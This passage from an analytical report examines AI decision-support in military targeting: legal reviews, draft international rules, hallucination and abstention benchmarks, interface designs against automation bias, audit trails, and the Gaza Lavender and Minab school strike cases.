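Assaad and Dorsey therefore propose legal checks at the planning, design, development and deployment stages. For the system that picked out the taxi firm, lawyers would first list the legal duties it affected, starting with verification. Engineers would then have to build it so that users could see the reasons for a nomination and auditors could examine them later. Tests before delivery would cover realistic terrain, perhaps including a town with two similar street names. Once the army was using the system, operators would train in their legal responsibilities as well as the software, and reviewers would reassess the system whenever it or its use changed.

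The continuing reviews would have helped most. Under the proposal, the audit that the colonel ignored could have gone to legal reviewers, who might have suspended the system even if he objected. But Assaad and Dorsey do not specify who would have the power to suspend it. If the reviewers lack that power, commanders could ignore their reports.

They also promise too much when they write that the method "will result in systems which are lawful". Their own account of Gaza suggests that a well-reviewed system can still be used in an unlawful campaign, and they concede that engineers may be unable to build proportionality safeguards into software.

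They consider models whose reasoning nobody can examine "ill-suited for military decision-making". Strictly applied, this would exclude every current large language model. A looser rule could require a summary to link each statement to a report that the officer can open. She could then check what the model wrote, as Article 57 requires, although the links would not explain how the model works.

### Making new international rules

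The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding. It recommends steps such as legal reviews, and training so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It does not specify how much training is enough or how a state would know that the training had worked. Human Rights Watch criticises international statements of this kind for using vague language about "responsibility" that could obscure duties states already have.

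Negotiations on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, have gone further. Experts spent three years drafting possible rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, includes a clause telling states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other provisions recommend training, displays that operators can understand, and legal reviews that are repeated after significant changes to how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

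The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It therefore leaves out officers who approve lists of recommended targets, even though automation bias is an obvious danger in their work. The clause could still help people who activate autonomous weapons or supervise them, as Patriot crews did. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the clause but wanted states to discuss where the bias would arise and what measures could prevent it.

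Kgomosotho (2025) warns in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* that promises to "mitigate" a problem can weaken absolute legal duties, such as states' duty under human rights law to eliminate discrimination. This concern applies only partly to automation bias, because no treaty forbids the bias itself. But a state might argue that one training course had mitigated the bias "as much as possible", even though Article 57 would still require staff to make every feasible check. The draft reduces this risk by presenting its measures as additions to existing legal obligations.

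The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's requirement of human control and judgement, but reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. States removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development, the stages at which engineers could still change a system cheaply. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on automation bias among the cuts.

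Discussions on decision support are at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for informal exchanges on military AI, to be held in Geneva in June 2026. The exchanges covered military AI as a whole, including software that recommends targets, but their purpose was to share views, not to negotiate a text. Human Rights Watch asked governments to discuss how precautions in attack apply to AI and to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews and reviews after strikes.

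ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November the parties to the weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on firmer rules. Reuters (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block the result.

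| Rule or process | Binding? | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 on precautions | Yes | Yes, whatever tools the staff use |
| Article 36 on weapons reviews | Yes, for parties to the Protocol | Disputed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes, explicitly |
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | No | No |
| UN exchanges, June 2026 | No, discussion only | Yes |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | States have not decided whether the future rules will bind | No, it concerns autonomous weapons |

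### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye took a similar view in another United Nations transcript. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the experts' text created no new legal duties and that each state would conduct weapons reviews according to its own obligations. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

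Both governments were discussing autonomous weapons, but the argument applies at least as well to decision support. Article 57 makes no exception for software. It already requires everything feasible, and a new treaty could hardly require more. A military that approves targets without looking at them is violating existing law and might violate a new treaty too. On this view, governments should focus on training, legal advice and enforcement.

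In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why it wants rules that go beyond existing law. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. An attacker may be allowed to strike the bus while it is carrying soldiers but not afterwards, and an autonomous weapon sent to find it may arrive after the soldiers have left. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and would ban those that target people. Under these rules, an army would give up some lawful attacks in order to make fewer mistakes.

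The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether to rely on a general standard or a fixed rule. The "everything feasible" standard can adapt to any weapon and any battle, but each government interprets it for itself, usually in secret. Austria told the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. A fixed rule is cruder and will sometimes forbid an attack that would have harmed no civilian, but outsiders can more easily tell when someone has broken it. After a strike, investigators might be able to tell from the wreckage that an autonomous weapon hit a bus, but they may never learn how long an officer looked at the file.

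The Red Cross proposals would do little about a language model that misreports a source to a human planner. Human Rights Watch addresses that problem more directly by calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards on data, human control, speed and transparency. The moratorium would prevent many AI errors, but it would also return some targeting work to tired analysts with incomplete files. Whether civilians would be safer depends on how well those analysts work without AI, which nobody has measured. A narrower ban on relying on unchecked AI output would preserve more of AI's benefits, but an army could evade it by counting a 20-second review as a check.

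| Defect | Existing law, if states apply it | New rules that Human Rights Watch wants |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Staff must make every feasible check, but no treaty sets a minimum time | Limits on speed and scale, so that the work stays within what users can mentally handle |
| Hallucination | Staff must verify the facts that make a target lawful, but may use a generative model to find them | No AI output as the basis for targeting until safeguards exist, and no unreliable data afterwards |
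| Opaque accountability | States must review new weapons and deal with violations, but can keep much of this secret | Traceable and explainable systems, public information about their use, and ways for victims to seek redress |

The case that existing law is enough is strongest for hallucination. Article 57 already forbids staff to bomb a building on the basis of an unverified summary when they had time to read the reports. The law also prohibits the right thing on automation bias, but it does little to help officers resist a commander who wants more targets. A published minimum time for planned strikes would give them some help. The case for new rules is strongest for accountability, because a state could take every precaution the law requires and still keep no record that a bereaved family or a foreign court could examine. The experts' report might have begun to change that for autonomous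 weapons, but governments removed traceability from it before adopting it.

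## System design as a remedy

Governments removed traceability from the experts' report, but any military can still demand it from the companies that build its software. Engineers can also reduce false outputs and help reviewers catch the rest. Most of these measures take extra time, and several cause staff to lose some correct information along with the false.

### Linking statements to documents

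Grounding, a common defence against hallucination, requires a model to answer from documents supplied with the question. Software searches a database for relevant passages, gives them to the model and instructs it to use nothing else. The model then links each statement to a passage. In the hypothetical strike on the seed warehouse, the sentence "rocket storage confirmed this month" would have needed a link, and an officer who followed it would have found nothing to support the claim.

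*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the sources that models cite support their claims. Models were told to cite sources as they answered hard questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions. An automatic checker then looked up the sources and read them. Web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 percent, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8 to 38.2 percent.

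| Model | Claims with a wrong or missing source | Claims that the source did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search access, the models usually cited a real and relevant source but often misstated its content. An officer who checks only that a link opens a genuine report would miss most of the errors.

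These rates are too high to apply directly to military summaries. Fan and colleagues chose questions about obscure details, the models often could not open PDF files, and both models now have stronger successors. An officer who wants a summary usually has the reports already. But a model can also misread a report it is given, as one did when it mistook a software identifier for the fingerprint of a malicious file.

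Errors can also spread through a conversation. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model processes its own earlier text each time it replies. A staff that questions one model all night could build on a mistake from the evening. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the software retrieve the original reports for every question.

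### Declining to answer

A model can avoid some errors by abstaining when it is unsure, although most tests discourage this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering is better than declining when

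*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

In this test *k* is 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is far too low for choosing targets. A staff that considered a false statement 19 times as bad as a missing one would want the model to answer only when it was at least 95 percent sure.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It answered 79 percent of questions correctly and about 12 percent wrongly, for a net score of 67. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. For two versions of Gemini 4, that rate was 4 percent, the lowest in the ranking. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a buyer also needs to know how many questions a model answers correctly.

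Refusals can make a model look safer than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, at 2.15 percent, mainly because it refused 31.5 percent of the requests. Of the packages it did name, 5.02 percent were invented, the highest share of any model tested.

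Instructing a model to abstain reduces hallucination but can also make it decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models. The instruction cut hallucination from between 30 and 50 percent to between 0 and 6 percent, but the two stronger models declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered. A separate gate that blocked doubtful answers caused no such refusals, but hallucination stayed at 18 to 24 percent. Combining the two reduced hallucination to between 0 and 4 percent. The weakest model failed mostly on questions with conflicting evidence, which is common in intelligence work.

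*PhantomBench* found a similar trade-off in open models. Those that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Models went wrong 33.4 percent of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but only 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. A targeting tool could therefore first ask whether any report mentions rockets at a site, and request a description only if one does.

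Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on wholly invented items than on obscure real ones, about which they tended to guess. Targeting largely involves obscure real things, such as a shed outside a small town, and these are the items on which abstention works worst.

When a model abstains, the officer has to go back to the reports, which takes longer but is safer than reading a false sentence. But the screen must make the gap obvious, because if the model cannot determine whether there is a clinic nearby and leaves the line blank, a hurried officer may assume there is none.

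### Calibrated scores

A calibrated system is right about 94 percent of the time when it gives a score of 94. Engineers can check this by collecting many outputs with similar scores and counting how many were correct. An officer could then use the score to decide which targets need the longest review.

A confidence score can be calibrated on average and still be unreliable for some groups of targets. Suppose a system gives a score of 94% to 1,000 targets, 900 in open desert and 100 in a town. If it is right about 873 of the desert targets and 67 of the town targets, it is right about 940 in total. The score is then perfectly calibrated overall, yet the system is wrong about a third of the town targets. Engineers would have to test the score separately for each kind of terrain and target, and some of those groups will contain too few examples to give a reliable figure.

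A calibrated score also gives little information about anything the system was not scoring. A score of 94 might mean that the object on a roof is probably an aerial, but an officer could easily take it to mean that the building is probably a militia's relay station.

### A second system as checker

A military can also have a second system compare each summary with its sources. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a falsehood. A checker that catches 90 percent of those 20 lets 2 through. But if the checker relies on the same faulty database as the first system, it may accept many of the same falsehoods, and if it catches only half, 10 get through.

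Two checkers can have the same weakness. If each misses one falsehood in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred will get past both. But if both rely on a database that lists a clinic as a barracks, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed. To find out how much a second checker adds, engineers have to test it on the errors the first one missed.

Models from different companies may share errors if they were trained on much of the same text. A checker is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as a new photograph or a current business directory.

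Checkers also raise false alarms. If the checker that catches 90 percent of faulty summaries also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 sound ones, staff receive 49 false alarms along with 18 correct ones. Staff may start dismissing the flags, or stop reading unflagged summaries.

Fan and colleagues compared their checker with two postgraduate students in judging whether a source supported a claim. The checker matched the students' consensus 87.9 percent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The checker is good enough for comparing models, but a targeting staff could not rely on it alone.

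### Explanations and confidence displays

The students took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten responses. They were reading academic papers, which take longer to read than most intelligence reports, but even a much faster reviewer could not check every claim in the 14 minutes available per target in the earlier staffing example. Designers therefore try to direct reviewers to the claims that most need checking.

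One popular remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations often make people more willing to accept a system without helping them spot its mistakes, and that some increase misplaced trust.

In one of these experiments, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps marking the areas that had influenced the AI. The overall differences between groups were not significant, but the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas. Software that outlines a suspicious shape under a tarpaulin could similarly draw an analyst's attention away from the playground next to it.

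Making explanations longer or shorter does not solve the problem. Romeo and Conti report that complex explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones misled psychiatrists who were choosing antidepressants. In an experiment with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. By this logic, a targeting tool should show an officer the exact sentence from the source report, the report's date, and any report that contradicts it. A paragraph on why the tool's conclusion is plausible would not help the officer check it.

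Confidence displays are meant to tell people when to be careful, but they have a mixed record. In an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, researchers compared simple explanations and uncertainty displays with designs that forced people to think by making them request the AI's advice, wait for it or give their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than the displays did. When it was right, people did about equally well with either, which suggests that the forcing designs did not make them reject much more good advice. However, people liked these designs less and found them more tiring.

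How a screen presents a score can also affect how much people check. In a study of hiring decisions, participants who saw one overall score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse. Warning participants that the system could make mistakes increased checking, while stressing their personal responsibility had no significant effect. A targeting tool could replace its single score of 94 with separate entries for location, identity and the date of the last observation.

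### Asking for the officer's judgement first

Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users verify information for themselves. One method is to hide the AI's answer until the user has given their own. They cite an experiment in which people judged a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to accept it when it was wrong.

Seeing the AI's answer first made doctors more accurate overall when reading heart traces and scans, but it also made them more likely to follow wrong advice. When the doctors answered first, some stuck to their initial view after the AI disagreed, and others came to trust the AI too much after it agreed. The best order may therefore depend on how often the system is right and how serious its mistakes are.

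Answering before seeing the AI's advice is also not enough by itself. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone strikes did so and still deferred to the advice far more than the West Point cadets, who could check it against a picture. An officer's first judgement probably helps most when the officer can still use evidence on the screen to defend or correct it.

In targeting, an officer who opens a nomination already knows that the software considers the building a target, even if the screen hides the score. To get an unprompted judgement, staff would have to mix in buildings that the software had not nominated. Adding one for every four nominations would give each reviewer 25 percent more files to read. The extra files would also serve as a check on reviewers, because officers who approved many of them would probably be approving too much.

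### Deliberate delay

A designer can also disable the approval button for a set time. Experiments in the review support giving people more time for some tasks. In a study of 40 people, those with less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion followed it more closely, while having longer to examine the evidence beforehand led people to trust their own judgement. Time pressure had a weaker effect in a task that required more reasoning.

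A delay works only if reviewers use it to examine the evidence. An officer who watches a two-minute countdown with the reports closed learns nothing. A better design would open the most important report during the wait and prompt the officer to mark the sentence that shows the building is a lawful target. As with a minimum review time, staff would need a way to skip the delay for urgent threats.

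### What these checks cost

Romeo and Conti describe the drawbacks mainly as mental effort, dislike and clinging to first impressions. A military would also have to plan for the time required. The table applies invented times to the earlier example of 20 reviewers, who together have 240 working hours in a shift to review 1,000 targets.

| Measure | Assumed extra time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | How staff might reject correct advice |
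|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 1 minute | 17 hours | A confusing explanation makes a sound nomination look doubtful |
| Confidence display | 10 seconds | 3 hours | Staff discard correct nominations that have middling scores |
| Own judgement first | 5 minutes | 83 hours | Officers cling to a mistaken first answer |
| Deliberate delay | 2 minutes | 33 hours | Officers find irrelevant reasons for doubt, or a mobile target leaves |

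Together these measures would take about 136 hours, more than half the shift. The headquarters could save time by requiring an independent judgement only for targets near civilians. If 200 of the 1,000 targets were near civilians, these judgements would take about 17 hours instead of 83.

Staff would also lose some correct nominations. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers normally catch 10 of them while rejecting 20 of the 980 correct ones. If asked for their own judgement first, they catch 16 wrong targets but reject 50 correct ones. The measure therefore prevents six more wrongful strikes but loses 30 more lawful targets. That loss is most serious if many of the 30 are mobile rocket launchers.

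### A record of one nomination

Some false nominations will pass every check, and investigators will then need records. GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched in 2023, recommends in *Responsible by Design* (2025) that militaries keep audit trails covering a system's whole life. These should record model settings, training and validation data, software patches, outputs and the points at which people intervened.

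In the hypothetical strike on the seed warehouse, nobody saved the query or noted which version of the model answered it. A useful record might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Compound at the edge of town, 14 March, 11:42 |
| Model | Summary tool 3.2, which replaced 3.1 on 9 March |
| Query | "Summarise military activity at this compound" |
| Data | Copies of the eleven reports, with their dates |
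| Output | "Rocket storage confirmed this month", with no link to a report |
| Edits | The officer cut two other sentences and left this one unchanged |
| Checks | The officer had the summary open for 42 seconds and opened no reports |
| Legal advice | The lawyer received the edited summary without the reports |
| Approval | The commander approved the target as a rocket store at 12:20 |

An investigator could compare the output with the reports and establish that the model had added the claim about rockets. The investigator could also see from the record that nobody in the chain had looked at the sources. The software had changed five days earlier, so the investigator could search every summary from version 3.2 for statements without links and warn other units before they acted on such statements.

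If the vendor had kept version 3.2, the investigator could run the same query 200 times. Finding the false sentence in 30 of the answers would show that the fault recurs. If the sentence never appeared, the model could still have produced it originally, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next.

The record would not show why the model wrote the sentence, whether the eleven reports were true, or what the officer was thinking during those 42 seconds. Even a note that the officer had opened a report would not prove that they had read it. The officer may have been careless, or may have been ordered to clear sixty summaries by noon. Logging the length of the queue and the deadline would help to distinguish these cases, and would bring the superior who set the deadline into the investigation.

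Logs can also prevent harm if someone looks at them in time. A commander who learned that officers had opened no reports for 700 of last week's 1,000 targets could slow the work down before anyone died. But an ambitious commander could use the same log to find the slowest reviewers and tell them to hurry. GC REAIM also recommends incident reports and secure channels for operators to report misuse, which would help when the commander is at fault.

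None of this makes anyone answer for the strike, since traceability is only evidence for accountability.

### What testing can establish

Testing before use can show how often a system fails under known conditions, whether an update has made it worse, and whether reviewers do better with the system than without it. A military that skips this testing will find out only in real operations, where failures can harm soldiers and civilians.

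Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated only about 1 percent of the time on LongFact, a test about well-documented topics. In their own test, on obscure topics and without web search, these models hallucinated 65 to 85 percent of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1 percent figure to a military whose work is more like the second test.

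Bo argued against Heller that war also changes after testing ends, and Assaad and Dorsey add that simulations cannot fully reproduce those changes. A system that engineers tested in a town in peacetime might misjudge the same town a month into a war, when families are living in a factory and driving at night to avoid air strikes. The software may have learned to treat both as signs of military activity.

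An adversary makes the problem worse. Suppose a system correctly recognises rocket launchers 98 times in 100, and most of its failures involve launchers under striped awnings, which were rare in the test. Once the enemy discovers this weakness, it will put an awning over every launcher, and the test's error rate will no longer apply. It could also park launchers next to market stalls, so that retraining the software to look for awnings makes it more likely to flag the market. Testers can imitate such an enemy, but they will not anticipate every tactic.

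Updates also weaken old test results, because they leave the military using a model that nobody tested. A newer model is not always safer for a given task. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the best of five recent models invented software packages about as often as the best model from 2024. GC REAIM recommends repeating the checks after significant updates and testing more often if a system learns while in use.

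Some developers publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's performance, intended uses and limits. GC REAIM considers these useful but insufficient for war, where systems must withstand deception and electronic attack. It adds that commanders would need qualified staff to explain the technical information in time to use it.

Testing is better at ruling systems out than at proving them safe. A targeting staff should not use a tool that invents facts when summarising twenty tidy pages. If a tool passes that test, it is ready for a limited trial in conditions similar to those of the test, with people checking its output and a plan for withdrawing it.

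### Responsible by design

GC REAIM groups measures like these under "responsibility by design". It says developers and militaries should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the beginning and maintain them until the system is retired. The commission argues for dealing with risks early because a system's eventual users may have little power to correct its flaws. It also wants engineers to ensure that humans keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions.

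According to the commission, engineers can set limits that a system may not cross, such as barring it from nominating anything on a no-strike list. They can also make it show evidence against its own output, so that an officer has grounds to challenge it, and have it flag morally difficult choices and leave them to a person.

In the taxi firm's case, evidence against the output would have been the most useful of these. A search of a business directory could have put the firm's name next to the score of 94. A fixed limit would have failed because nobody had put the firm on a no-strike list. A flag for difficult choices would probably have failed too, because the system had confused two streets, and that error would not have registered as a difficult choice.

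Critics can reply that design cannot fix incentives. The colonel who ignored the audit could also have turned off the directory search if it slowed his staff down. Assaad and Dorsey, who sat on the commission's expert advisory group and favour a similar approach, support this objection. They write that developers and militaries now put speed and scale ahead of legal compliance, and that they have often sidelined testing or deliberately cut it short. Fixing a military system after deployment, as companies do with shopping apps, is too late for people already killed in a strike.

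GC REAIM asks states to create "positive incentives" for companies and to demand evidence, before signing a contract, that a developer has reduced the risks. A government could, for example, withhold part of the payment if auditors find too many unsupported statements in a monthly sample. That would give the company a reason to care about accuracy, but it would do less about a commander who wants more targets. The government may also want speed as much as the commander does.

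Kahn is more hopeful about militaries. She agrees that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but argues that armed forces could manage the risks better than companies do because they have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and training. Her argument doesn't show that they will choose to do so.

Design can still make bad choices harder to make and easier to trace. If turning off the directory search required a second officer's consent and was permanently logged, the colonel might hesitate. If he went ahead, investigators would know who had removed the safeguard and when. But his superiors could approve the change for the whole army, and the software would then work as they wanted.

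## Gaza and Minab as test cases

Israeli intelligence officers have described an army-wide decision in Gaza that reportedly let staff act on a program's recommendations without looking at the intelligence behind them. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seems instead to have gone wrong because the right information, though somebody had it, never reached the people choosing targets. Neither government has published a full account, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

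### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used software called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 its website said the system extracts intelligence automatically and passes recommendations to human analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that such a system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

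Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 percent were correct, and then let staff adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

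The military denied this, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

It is therefore established that the military used software to recommend targets, but the 20-second reviews, the 37,000 names and the 90 percent accuracy rate are claims by anonymous officers that the military disputes. If the last two figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody has published how many of them the military attacked. Checking that a target was male would have caught an error only when the person marked was a woman.

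### Automation bias or policy?

By the officers' own account, the 20-second approvals look more like policy than automation bias, though writers often cite them as the latter. The army had measured the error rate and had told staff that they did not need to open the intelligence. According to later reporting, commanders chose the confidence level that a nomination had to reach, and it was not fixed in the software. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such rules may not be overestimating the machine's reliability.

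The choice of threshold can change how many civilians are marked, even if officers trust the system no more than before. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 people score 90 or more, including 100 civilians, and 6,000 score 70 or more, including 900 civilians. A commander who runs short of targets and lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 would add 800 civilians to the list. Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked did change with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

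Training officers to doubt the software would do little about this, because an officer who doubts it still has to apply the commander's threshold. The remedies for a bad policy are a higher threshold, a minimum review time and consequences for whoever set the rules. The army probably had time to review each name for longer than 20 seconds. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 26 days. Israel's commanders could reply that they were at war with a group that had just killed about 1,200 people and hid among civilians. But Abraham's sources said the army often struck these men at home with their families, and a man asleep at home is seldom an urgent threat.

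If the military's denial is accurate, its rules required an independent examination, and an officer who spent 20 seconds on it broke them. Automation bias or lax supervision would then be the more likely explanation, and training and inspections would be the better remedies.

The two can also combine. Commanders may have trusted the 90 percent figure more than they should have. Accuracy measured on a sample at one threshold does not reliably predict accuracy for the names that a lower threshold adds, and those names are the most likely to be wrong. That would be automation bias at headquarters, which a course for junior officers would not correct. Legally, a commander who knew the error rate would be in much the same position as the colonel who had read the audit, because both would know that some targets were wrong but not which ones.

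### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. It was a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran, and about 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with Marta Bo.

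A UN fact-finding mission reported on the strike in September, and YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives its main findings. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children moved upstairs, where the second killed many of them. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that missed the base.

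Counts of the dead differ:

- The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, while Minab's prosecutor gave 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
- American public radio reported at least 165 civilians dead in March, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).
- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, a figure that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats.
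- Iranian state media gave 168, but news outlets disagree about what that number covers. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, makes it the total, "most of them children". KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* makes it 168 children plus 14 teachers, or 182 people.

The figures range from about 156 to 182. The lower ones are probably closer to the truth, because they came later and the UN's figure rests on its own investigation.

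### What went wrong with the data

The explanations for the strike are not equally well supported.

| Statement | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An American Tomahawk missile hit the school | Established, although Washington has not formally accepted responsibility | Video, munitions analysis, the UN inquiry and the military's own preliminary finding |
| The target data were out of date | Well supported | People briefed on the preliminary finding told several news organisations, and the UN mission thought it the most likely explanation |
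| An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but the note never reached the target database | Reported | A newspaper investigation, which senators later cited |
| Staff bypassed warnings to check old intelligence again | Reported | Three anonymous sources who spoke to one broadcaster |
| An AI model nominated the school or summarised its file | Unknown | No public evidence |
| The pace of an AI-assisted campaign led staff to skip the check | Inference | The number of targets and the alleged motive of "expediency" |

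The building once belonged to the naval base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. But US Central Command drew up the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN.

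The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Los Angeles Times reporting on the missing note. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

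The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the new entrances and the play area had appeared, and an attentive analyst might have recognised a school even in the old imagery.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the military ignored these alerts for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike. One said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. In a letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

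### What Maven and Claude did

The United States used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, throughout the campaign. According to Klare, the Pentagon's AI chief said the system identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions.

Accounts conflict on what the language models did. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, generated 2,000 of them. Defense One, as described earlier, denied that Claude recommended targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes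 Claude's role as the modest one of scanning and summarising documents.

None of these accounts shows that a model picked the school. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff choose in advance from a list the United States has built up over decades. Bo, relying on The New York Times, thought it unlikely that Claude was the primary cause.

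Maven's role is harder to rule out. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said analysts build target databases on Maven, and entries may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. The Los Angeles Times placed the faulty record in MIDB. Both accounts could be true if Maven displays MIDB's records, but no official has confirmed that it displayed the school's record. The public also doesn't know whether Maven moved the compound up the first day's target list, or whether the ignored alerts appeared in Maven or another program.

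If the reports are right, this was stale data and not a hallucination, so comparing a summary with its source would have revealed nothing.

### Nobody has answered for it

The military opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent (2026). In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded only that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

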